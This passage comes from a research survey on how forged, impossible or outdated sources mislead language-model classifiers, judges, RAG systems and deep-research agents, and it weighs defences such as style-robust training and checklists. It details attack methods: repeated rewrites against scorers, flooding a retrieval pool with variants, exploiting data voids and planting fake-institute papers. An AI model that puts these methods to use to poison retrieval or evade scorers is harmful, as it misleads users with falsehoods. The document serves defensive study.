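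An attack helps a forger only if the edited text still makes the false claim. The researchers read 80 of the most successful examples and found that 82.5% kept the original meaning or changed it only slightly. Of the 20 claims with evidence, 5 had changed substantially. In one, the edit changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987.

The results of a public contest were less favourable to attackers. The organisers, Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), asked participants to make small changes to texts that would mislead several classifiers, as described in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. One entry, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), combined several attack methods across five kinds of text. In the contest's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, annotators judged that 318 of 680 texts had kept their meaning, 246 had changed it and 116 made no sense. Fewer than half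 were therefore usable, although the annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

Language models can probably make such edits more fluent. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) applied BODEGA's measures to attacks written with language models.

### References shown to language-model judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers, which is similar to prompting a model to score credibility. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested whether these judges favour answers with added book citations, website references or quotations from famous people. The method came from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who had found that judges treated even irrelevant references as a sign of quality.

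*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) could not reproduce this weakness in GPT-4o-mini. Adding genuine references from reputable sources did not make the judge favor an answer, even when a more careful version worked them into the text. The judge often called the citations "unnecessary" and lowered the score because of them. Similarly, Khurana and colleagues found that citations reduced some models' confidence in the claims they accompanied.

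A forger might do better with invented references than this experiment did with real ones, because a forger can make an invented reference fit a claim perfectly without being limited by what a real work contains. To detect the forgery, a judge that only reads the text would have to recognise that the cited work does not exist.

### Impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested newer models on the statistics a source gives to support its claim, a signal that is harder to judge. The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. In each of more than a million trials, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave its own estimate. The chats were about a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease.

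One of the sources, an analyst, gave the claim as a bare number, with a suitable method, with that method and valid statistics, with that method and impossible statistics, or with technical jargon that did not fit the task. In the retention chat, the analyst estimated 75% from 2,400 accounts. The impossible version gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would need about 8 million accounts.

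The researchers measured the analyst's influence with an index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means the estimate matches that average, and 1 means it matches the analyst's figure. If the other sources average 46% and the analyst gives 75%, an estimate of 60.5% has an SPI of 0.5.

When all the other sources disagreed with the analyst, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.445 over a bare claim. Part of that gain came from the description of the method and part from the statistics. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of the part that came from statistics:

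(SPI with impossible statistics − SPI with method only) / (SPI with valid statistics − SPI with method only) ≈ 0.74

A reader who noticed the flaw would give such statistics no credit, which would make this ratio zero or negative.

The average is 74%, but there is a large difference between subjects. This difference also appears in a second measure, the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence. The measure covers all patterns of agreement between the sources, and a share of 25% means equal weight.

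| Model | Retention: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Disease: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
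| OLMo 3.1 | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

For retention, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no credit, which is close to the right response. For disease, all six models gave more weight to an impossible correlation of 0.97 than to the valid one of 0.71. Measurement error limits the true value to about 0.75, but a reader who doesn't know that would take 0.97 as better evidence.

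The advertising flaw was even harder to spot. The analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003, but the minimum possible with 14 regions under one kind of test is about 0.0003. The message didn't specify that the analyst had used that test, so missing the problem was partly excusable.

When Pradhan and Goley showed models only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review, the models often found the flaws. They identified the impossible interval in the retention claim in at least 95% of reviews. Five models found the flaw in the disease claim in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 found it in only 20%. No model found the flaw in the advertising claim in more than 23% of reviews. The models also criticised every valid claim, so a scorer that relies only on asking a model for problems would also reject honest passages.

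In their reasoning traces, written before the answer, the models sometimes raised an objection that had little effect on the answer. In the retention chats, the three Claude models questioned the impossible interval in 15% to 29% of traces. When they did, Opus still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time, Sonnet 48% and Haiku 77%. In one trace, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous and adopted it exactly. For the other two subjects, the Claude models questioned the statistic in at most 6.3% of traces. GPT-5.4's traces were not available.

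These percentages are approximate because another model classified the traces. In a check of 100 traces, its labels for whether the reasoning had questioned the source matched a human annotator's 81 times. Turning off reasoning did not remove the weakness in the four models that have that option.

Pradhan and Goley then trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo. When tested on a different subject from the one they were trained on, the classifiers distinguished suitable methods from unsuitable jargon with an AUC of 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo. They barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones, with AUCs of 0.52 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Both models therefore seem to represent whether a method sounds appropriate, but seem to lack a general representation of whether statistics are possible.

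A forger would need to imitate the right field, since jargon from the wrong one added little influence. Giving another source a senior title made no measurable difference, and hints about conflicts of interest changed the SPI by only 0.018. Presentation mattered most when no other source supported the analyst, as with the Einstein passage among four about Röntgen. However, the chats were short and artificial, and nobody has repeated the test on passages with credibility labels.

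### Ten attempts

A forger can rewrite a rejected passage and try again. If each rewrite passes the scorer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n rewrites passes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a scorer accepts each rewrite with probability p = 0.2, independently of the others, a forger who tries n = 10 rewrites has a 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89 chance of getting at least one accepted.

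| Chance that one rewrite passes | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99% |

The assumption most likely to fail is that each rewrite of a story passes or fails independently. Suppose a scorer accepts every version of one false story in five and rejects every version of the other four. Its average pass rate is also 20%, but the chance that at least one of ten rewrites of a randomly chosen story passes is still only 20%. Real scorers probably fall between these two cases. A scorer that responds to the claim itself will score rewrites alike, which protects against repeated attempts, but a test with one attempt per story can't measure that protection.

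Limiting queries would stop most of the attacks in the BODEGA benchmark, where attackers could see exact scores and query a classifier as often as they liked. Seven of the eight methods used the scores to guide their edits, and needed between 27 and 2,605 queries per text on average. With a limit of 20, they would usually run out of queries before finishing, and hiding the scores would leave them nothing to guide their edits. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, so BODEGA gives attackers more information than they would have in practice.

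The eighth method, a paraphrasing program from 2018, did not use the scores. It reversed between 41% and 82% of decisions, depending on the task, with about 12 queries per text. If those queries covered ten independent rewrites, each rewrite had roughly a 5% to 16% chance of reversing the decision. Most of the output was useless to a forger because it no longer resembled the original, with an average similarity in meaning between 0.09 and 0.38 on a scale of 0 to 1. Current language models paraphrase far better, but their rewrites would not necessarily reverse as many decisions.

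Secrecy protects less if the operator uses a publicly available scorer, because an attacker can practise on a copy without a query limit. An attacker who knows the training data could also train a substitute scorer.

In RAG, the forger may not need feedback. Someone who can publish ten versions of the Einstein story can let the system score them all. At a pass rate of 20%, two would get a high label on average, and if the results were independent, the chance of at least one would be 89%. Capping queries has no effect on this approach, but capping new documents from one source or checking for near-duplicates would reduce the number of attempts.

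### Defences and their costs

The best-tested defence trains a detector on the same article in several styles. Wu and colleagues call their version SheepDog. For each training article, a language model writes one version in a sober style and one in a sensational style. Training then minimises

L = L_style + L_news + L_attr

The first term penalises the detector when its prediction for a rewrite differs from its prediction for the original. The second penalises wrong predictions. The third trains it to identify what is wrong with a false article, such as a lack of credible sources.

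| Articles | RoBERTa, original → restyled | SheepDog, original → restyled |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 → 76.2 | 88.4 → 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 → 71.0 | 75.8 → 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 → 52.5 | 93.0 → 85.6 |

SheepDog lost no accuracy on the original articles, so its main drawback is the computation it requires. LUN's 6,000 training articles require at least 12,000 rewrites. Most of the benefit came from these rewrites. Without them, the F1 score on restyled LUN articles fell to 53.3.

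GPT-3.5 wrote both the training rewrites and the restyled test articles, which could have made the test too easy. When Llama 2 wrote the training versions instead, the score on restyled LUN articles was still 81.9. The test did not include an attacker who kept revising a text to fool SheepDog.

Scoring a claim against evidence makes style less relevant, but it did not make BODEGA's classifiers hard to fool. BERT reached an F1 score of 0.94 when it received a claim with the relevant Wikipedia sentences, compared with 0.75 on partisan news, but the best attacks did about equally well on both tasks. Attackers in this test could edit the evidence as well as the claim, which is possible with Wikipedia but not with a protected reference collection. The benchmark also supplied the right evidence, whereas a working system would have to find it for every claim and would fail for some recent or obscure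 ones. Comparing the retrieved passages with one another avoids that search but has other risks.

A cheaper option is to tell the model what to check. Pradhan and Goley added a checklist that asked whether the precision fits the sample size, whether correlations exceed known limits and whether the method suits the study. Its effect on the SPI, again with the analyst alone against the other sources, was as follows:

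| Model | Impossible statistics, before → after | Valid statistics, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
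| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |

The checklist widened the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, although the researchers describe the result as blanket scepticism. In GPT-5.4, it reduced the valid source's influence by only 0.04 and the false one's by 0.22. Valid statistics lost much more influence in Sonnet, 0.30, and impossible statistics became more influential than before in Qwen and OLMo. The checklist also had an advantage because it named the kinds of error that the researchers had planted. A general instruction to think critically had almost no effect.

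Scoring a passage on its source metadata as well as its text would limit what rewriting can achieve, but how much depends on how the system combines the two scores. Suppose the Einstein story scores 0.9 on its text and 0.2 on its source, and passages need 0.5 to pass. Averaging the scores gives 0.55, so the story passes. Pan and colleagues' formula takes the minimum, which gives 0.2, so the story fails. An attacker could raise that score only by forging the metadata.

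Neither BODEGA nor the SheepDog experiments tested a text check combined with a source check, so it is uncertain how many honest passages the combination would reject. If the text check passes 90% of honest passages, the source check passes 80%, and the two err independently, requiring both would keep 72%. The rejected honest passages would come mainly from new and small publishers without an established rating.

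Human review could recover some of those passages. Przybyła and colleagues recommend using classifiers to prioritize texts for human reviewers instead of making the final decision, because people easily notice many of the manipulated texts. An operator could limit human review to passages with a high text score and a low source rating, which would include both passages from honest newcomers and well-written forgeries.

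## Fake journals, agencies and news sites on the open web

A chatbot that searches the web takes its passages from whatever pages a search engine returns, so its operator can't decide who adds documents, as the operator of a private collection can. Anyone can register a web address that sounds like a newspaper or a research institute. An experiment from July 2026 measured how often research tools adopt a falsehood from an invented institute, and several audits have found popular chatbots repeating stories from fake news sites.

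### From a published page to an answer

A forged page has to pass several steps before it can change an answer. A crawler must find it and add it to a search index. The search engine must then return it for the user's question, or for one of the searches the system derives from that question. Finally, the model must accept its claim over whatever else it has read. If the false claim can reach the answer only in this way, then

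P(false answer) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(believed | retrieved)

If a page has a 50% chance of being indexed, a 20% chance of being returned for a matching question once indexed, and a 60% chance of being accepted as true once returned, it would lead to wrong answers for 6% of matching questions on average.

Citing a forged page is a separate outcome from repeating its claim. A chatbot may link to the page while calling it false, or repeat the claim and link to a different site. Even a critical link can help the forger if readers take it as a sign that the page is respectable.

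A forger can make a fake page more likely to be retrieved by choosing a subject that few other pages cover. Researchers call a topic with little reliable information a data void.

### Invented institutes and research agents

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents, which split a question into parts, run many searches and write a long report. The researchers added false documents directly to the pool that the agents searched instead of publishing them on the web, so the experiment skips the indexing step.

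For each of 100 research tasks, a language model (DeepSeek-V4 Pro) invented one false conclusion and 15 institutions, five each of high, medium and low authority. It then wrote up the conclusion for each institution as an academic paper, a news article, a blog post and a social media post, producing 6,000 documents. One task was about how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a chemistry program, "Gaussian 23", had a new keyword that solved the problem, improved accuracy by at least 17.3% and was already in use by 92% of research groups in the field. The institutions ranged from an "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" to a "Gaussian Software Enthusiasts Forum". The model was instructed to write equally well for every institution and to change only the apparent publisher and its address.

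Five models with web search then checked each document, and the researchers kept it only if all five classified it as misleading. They also confirmed by hand that all 100 conclusions were false. After these checks and a manual screening for quality, 5,933 documents remained.

The tests covered two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as false only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it just quoted or disputed it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the reports and agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

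Without planted documents, no report by the open-source agents reached the false conclusion. That is a weak baseline, since an agent would hardly invent the same keyword and percentages by itself. One planted document raised the average to 54.7%, three raised it to 61.0%, and five gave 58.3%. Up to three documents were available in the comparison of sources:

| Planted documents | Requested length in words | False reports, open-source agents | False reports, Gemini Deep Research |
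|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 1,200–2,000 | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 1,200–2,000 | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 1,200–2,000 | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 700–1,100 | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 450–800 | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 120–300 | 37.5% | 28% |

In the open-source agents, the rate of false reports was 14.8 points higher for papers from famous-sounding institutes than for papers from unknown centres or forums, which still produced three quarters as many. In Gemini, the low-authority papers produced almost no false reports. But the researchers could not insert documents into Gemini's own search, so they supplied them as local files, which Gemini may treat differently from web pages.

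The comparison may understate how much a respected name helps, because the false conclusion in the catalyst task included an endorsement from a supposed review in *Nature Catalysis*. The version on the hobbyists' forum therefore also cited a leading journal.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that looking like a paper is a stronger cue than institutional authority. But the ranking of the four formats matches their ranking by length in both columns. A longer document gives an agent more text to copy and more apparent evidence, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of academic style. Comparing papers, blogs and posts cut to the same length would settle the question.

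The rate of false reports rose from 40.5% when the false documents appeared in the first search to 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Later searches apparently gave the agent a chance to drop the false claim. A false document's position in the search results hardly mattered.

The researchers also measured two of the steps in the formula above, retrieval and belief. Multiplying them gives the share of false reports:

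| Model | WebThinker: retrieved × adopted | DeerFlow: retrieved × adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | 72% × 76.4% = 55% | 94% × 80.9% = 76% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98% × 51.0% = 50% | 97% × 61.9% = 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% × 65.2% = 60% | 96% × 67.7% = 65% |

A forged page on the open web competes with every other page, so it would usually appear in far fewer searches. If DeerFlow with DeepSeek-V4 Pro retrieved it for 10% of matching tasks and adopted it as often as before, 6.8% of the reports on those tasks would be false.

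All three models in the table were among the five that had judged every planted document misleading when checking was their only task. Agents built on these models still adopted the falsehood while writing a report. Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap with impossible statistics.

Without defences, 60–76% of DeerFlow's reports were false. Telling the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified lowered the range to 37–57%, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, the range was 15–62%, and Intern-S1-Pro did worse than with either one alone. The checking agent searched the same pool, so it could find the planted documents again and count them as confirmation.

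### Local newspapers run from Moscow

*Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reports an audit of ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The audit used false stories from 167 websites posing as local news outlets. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, had created the sites. Some had invented names, such as the "Boston Times". "The Houston Post" reused the name of a real newspaper from the last century, and "San Fran Chron" imitated the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

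The chatbots included ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. One credited ChicagoChron.com with "a reputation for accuracy", and another called an article from "The Houston Post" a "credible news report". Sadeghi did not say which chatbot gave which answer. None of the ten companies replied to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

Each chatbot answered 57 prompts, covering 19 stories in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request to produce disinformation. Of the 570 answers, 152 stated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a caution, for the reported total of 31.75%. The audit gives no separate results for the three forms, so the total does not show how often an ordinary question led to a false answer. All 181 answers that repeated a falsehood could have come from the 190 prompts that openly requested disinformation.

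When NewsGuard asked about "Greg Robertson", a supposed Secret Service agent who had found a wiretap at Donald Trump's home, several chatbots repeated the story and cited FlagStaffPost.com and HoustonPost.org. The Secret Service told NewsGuard it had no record of an employee with that name.

### The Pravda network

A second Russian operation relied more on volume. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that a network of sites called Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots, and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims in about a third of their answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of the answers repeated the claims, 48.2% debunked them and 18.2% were inconclusive, and the network has 150 domains.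 The news site Nukta reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly. NewsGuard's public summary contains no replies from the companies.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, found a much lower figure a few weeks later. On 22 April 2025, it tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 with 13 prompts, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

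The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions and for mixing claims that the chatbot repeated with claims that it flagged as disinformation. The breakdown above partly addresses the last criticism, since it counts debunked claims separately. The two audits also differed in their chatbots and most of their prompts, and one set of questions could easily be harder than the other. With only 13 prompts, choosing a few different ones could have changed the 5% figure considerably.

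Most of the 34 links came with some warning. Four answers used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30 answers, about two thirds described the claims as unverified or connected the sites with disinformation, and a third presented the claims as one side of "conflicting reports".

In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported that Gemini and other chatbots had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including for a claim that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. The same month, OECD's *AI Chatbot Claude Cites Russian Disinformation Sources in News Responses* (2026), an AI-generated summary, described a German study in which Agora Digitale Transformation found that chatbots, particularly Claude, had cited manipulated content from a Russian disinformation network as legitimate news.

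### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania to show her students how false information enters language models. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she also made up a university and a researcher because she expected both to look credible. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are not peer reviewed.

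The forged papers contained many signs that they were fake. *Bixonimania*, a preprint by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), lists a lead author whose name translates as "the Lying Loser". The papers' acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper includes a statement that it was entirely made up. Even the abstract of *Bixonimania* gives "blue light" a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that actually runs from green to red.

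Three chatbots treated bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on a report in *Nature*, quotes Copilot as calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested allergies and other real conditions, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out.

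This evidence consists of individual answers, without a count of how many attempts failed. Neither magazine reports a reply from Microsoft, Google or OpenAI.

The academic format does not fully explain Copilot's answer, because the preprint by Izgubljenovic and colleagues only went online afterwards, on 6 May 2024. Copilot must have relied on something else, such as the blog posts or the other preprint. The short delay also suggests that it found the term through web search, since new training data usually takes longer to reach users.

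A real peer-reviewed journal later cited the fake research and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the chatbots more confident that the invented disease was real. The preprint server withdrew the fake paper on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it.

### A respected name or an empty subject

In these cases, the forger benefits from both a credible-looking source and a lack of other information. A false claim that Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics has to overcome the pages that name Röntgen, but no pages contradict a claim that Einstein won an invented "Uppsala Medal". In the weighted vote described earlier, a source with an estimated reliability of 51% has a log-odds weight of only 0.04, but it wins if no other source answers the question.

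Sadeghi's audit allows a rough comparison, because the stories came from one network and used the same kind of forged names. When NewsGuard asked whether Ukraine's president had bought two superyachts with Western aid, nearly all the chatbots refuted the claim and cited fact-checks. When it asked about an Egyptian journalist supposedly murdered for revealing a villa purchase, several chatbots repeated the story from ClearStory.news. The *New York Times*, *Wired* and others had already exposed that site as part of a Russian operation. Perhaps a search for the journalist returned the false article but not the articles about the site.

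The Pravda audit also points to scarcity. Of the 34 links reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 14 came from NewsGuard's narrow prompts and 20 from the researchers' own narrow prompts. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that data voids explain the links better than deliberate manipulation does. But a forger can look for data voids and publish in them, and the researchers acknowledge that someone may create a void artificially. Obscure questions would therefore be more likely to turn up false sources under either explanation.

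When news breaks, chatbots temporarily have few reliable sources to retrieve. In the June 2025 audit by NewsGuard (2025), the falsehood chatbots repeated most widely was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during the war with Israel.

Publishing a fact-check where none existed does not always correct models' answers, since a model must also retrieve the fact-check and rely on it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in August that several models gave misinformation about false claims circulating online both before and after it published articles on them.

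Zhu and colleagues varied the source's name but not the amount of true information, so their experiment measures the advantage of a trusted name but not the advantage of scarce true information. A fuller test would combine high- and low-authority sources with zero, one or four true pages that directly contradict the claim. If scarcity matters most, the obscure source should do nearly as well as the famous one when there are no true pages, and both should fail when there are four. If the famous source still succeeds against four, the name has its own effect. Schuster and colleagues' tests with repeated tables suggest that several true pages would often outweigh the name, but those tests used short prompts and older models.

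### What an audit of a live chatbot can measure

An audit can show that a chatbot gave a false answer to a certain prompt on a certain day, but it usually cannot show where the falsehood came from unless the auditors can see which pages the system retrieved. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did not use a Pravda link to support it. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini's support for the claims may have come from another site, its training data, or the wording of the question.

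A low rate of false answers is just as hard to interpret, because the search may never have returned the forged page, or the model may have read it and rejected it. In the WebThinker results above, Qwen and Intern-S1-Pro had similar rates of false reports, 50% and 55%. But Qwen retrieved planted documents in nearly every task and rejected about half of them, while Intern-S1-Pro retrieved them less often and accepted three quarters. Qwen would therefore benefit more from better search filtering, and Intern-S1-Pro from better checking of sources. An audit of the final reports alone could not reveal this difference.

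The two audits also don't show whether Copilot used credibility labels to choose or weigh its sources. Copilot may have had outside ratings of the sites it cited, because Microsoft licensed NewsGuard's data in 2024 for uses that included Copilot.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the share of false answers in NewsGuard's audits had doubled in a year, during which chatbots gained web access and declined fewer prompts. Refusals fell from 25% of answers in June 2024 to 11.5% in June 2025. But excluding refusals, the share of answers that repeated a falsehood fell from 42% to 32%, although the two audits used different claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots in January 2026 at more than 28%. These audits cover false claims in the news from any source, so they don't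 measure the rate for forged sites specifically.

Rankings of individual chatbots are based on few answers. Euronews (2025) reported August 2025 rates of 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. NewsGuard's June audit had used 30 prompts per chatbot, and if the August audit did too, the two chatbots differed by two answers.

The choice of prompts can also decide the result. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* justifies its three kinds of prompt by saying they reflect how people use chatbots. That is a fair reason to test all three, but a combined rate still doesn't show how an ordinary reader would fare. When ISD audited chatbots for links to Russian state-attributed sources, its researchers used new accounts and connected through the countries whose languages they were testing, so that search history and location would not affect the answers.

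AI companies could remove much of the uncertainty by giving auditors a log of each search and the pages it returned. Without their help, an auditor could publish a harmless claim about an invented subject on a new site, ask chatbots about it before and after, and check the site's server log for their visits. If a chatbot visited the page and then correctly refused to repeat the claim, the model had probably read the page and rejected it. If the log showed no visit, the model might still have read a copy stored by a search engine.

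## Ratings that are out of date

Someone who buys a respected magazine's lapsed web address may inherit the magazine's old credibility rating. A good rating can also become outdated without any forgery, for example when a journal retracts (formally withdraws) a paper but an index keeps a copy that isn't marked as retracted. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that chatbots and research tools often used retracted papers without a warning.

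CAG's formula lowers the credibility label of an old passage but does not adjust for an old rating of its source. A story published yesterday may carry a source rating from 2019. To detect this, a system must record when someone last checked the source.

### How a rating reaches the model

NewsGuard's journalists assess each news site against nine criteria worth 100 points in total, and a score of 60 or more counts as reliable. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), a site gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content and 7.5 for disclosing its ownership and financing. *MurkySky* (2025), a study of news on the social network Bluesky, explains that the journalists invite a site to respond if it fails a criterion, and that senior editors then review the rating.

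With these weights, even a current rating may not reveal a change of owner. If a site with a perfect score is sold to someone who conceals his identity, its score falls to 92.5. If he also repeatedly publishes falsehoods, it falls to 70.5, still above 60. Such a site would probably fail other criteria too, but an operator who stores only "reliable" or "unreliable" could miss a drop of almost 30 points.

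Media Bias/Fact Check, another widely used list, labels outlets by political leaning and reliability. *News consumption and social media regulations policy* (2021) describes its bias score as the average of four ratings from 0 to 10.

It is unclear how often either list revises a rating. *MurkySky* describes NewsGuard's updates as regular but gives no interval. There is also little evidence on how closely such lists agree. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) notes that another list, Open Sources, often marked as unreliable the sites that NewsGuard scored below 40. Agreement is easiest on the worst sites, so this doesn't show whether lists agree about a respectable site in decline.

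Researchers often work from static copies of these lists. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) gathered assessments from eight sites into one dataset, and *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* took its labels from that dataset two years later.

Each copy of a rating adds a delay. Suppose a publisher reviews every site on its list once a year, and an operator imports the list every three months, rebuilds the index every month and keeps finished answers for a week. If a site changes just after its review, the change could take 365 + 91 + 30 + 7 = 493 days to reach every answer. Rebuilding the index daily would shorten this by only 29 days, because most of the delay comes from the yearly review.

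A system can also have a correction in its index and still leave it out of the answer. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Aaron Tay tested academic search tools on two retracted papers. The search engine Scite marked one of them as retracted, but its assistant summarised the paper without the warning. Another tool, Undermind, mentioned one retraction and missed the other. Tay attributes the difference to whether the title in Undermind's records included the word "RETRACTED". He also uploaded a PDF with a large retraction stamp to OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both summarised it without a warning. These were a few informal tests of mid-2025 products.

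### Domains, journals and papers

A publisher rents its web address, and if it stops paying, someone else can eventually register it. Systems that look up ratings by address then give the new owner the old publisher's rating, as with the defunct magazine in the Nobel example. An honest publisher that takes over an address with a bad record can likewise inherit a "low" rating.

A journal is hijacked when an impostor copies its name and registration number onto another website, or takes over its lapsed web address, and typically charges researchers to publish there. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) links to a Hijacked Journal Checker that the site maintains. If a system looks up ratings by journal title, it will give the impostor's articles the real journal's label. That label may be up to date and correct for the real journal, so a newer rating would not fix the mistake.

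Retracting a paper usually leaves the journal's rating unchanged. Retraction notices are often easy to find. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a breast cancer paper, retracted on 12 May 2025, that both the publisher and the medical index PubMed had marked clearly. But a system that copied the paper a month before the retraction would hold an unmarked version until someone updated it.

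### Retracted papers in answers

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three chatbots the conclusion of each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked which study had reached it.

| Model | Answers based on a retracted paper | Of these, no mention of the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 28 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 37 | 15 |
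| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 1 | 82 |

The questions pointed directly at retracted papers, so the first column mostly measures how well a model can find a given study. An ordinary question about stem cells would lead to these papers less often. The second column is more worrying, because ChatGPT gave no warning in 38% of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok gave none in 54%. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but not out of caution, since it also invented references for all 20 valid papers in a control test.

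*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) used broader questions. They tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each paper, they asked for a topic overview, relevant articles and a summary, then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools marketed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none.

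On the two general questions, Microsoft Copilot showed the fewest papers without a warning (2) and SciSpace the most (8). Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools rely on databases that do not regularly synchronise with sources such as PubMed, but their test could not confirm this. They marked vague warnings such as "controversial" as wrong, which lowered the scores somewhat.

The best evidence that updating the data helps is a before-and-after test reported in MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), which used questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. In June 2025, Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. In August it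 cited 5, though other changes to the product may have contributed to the drop.

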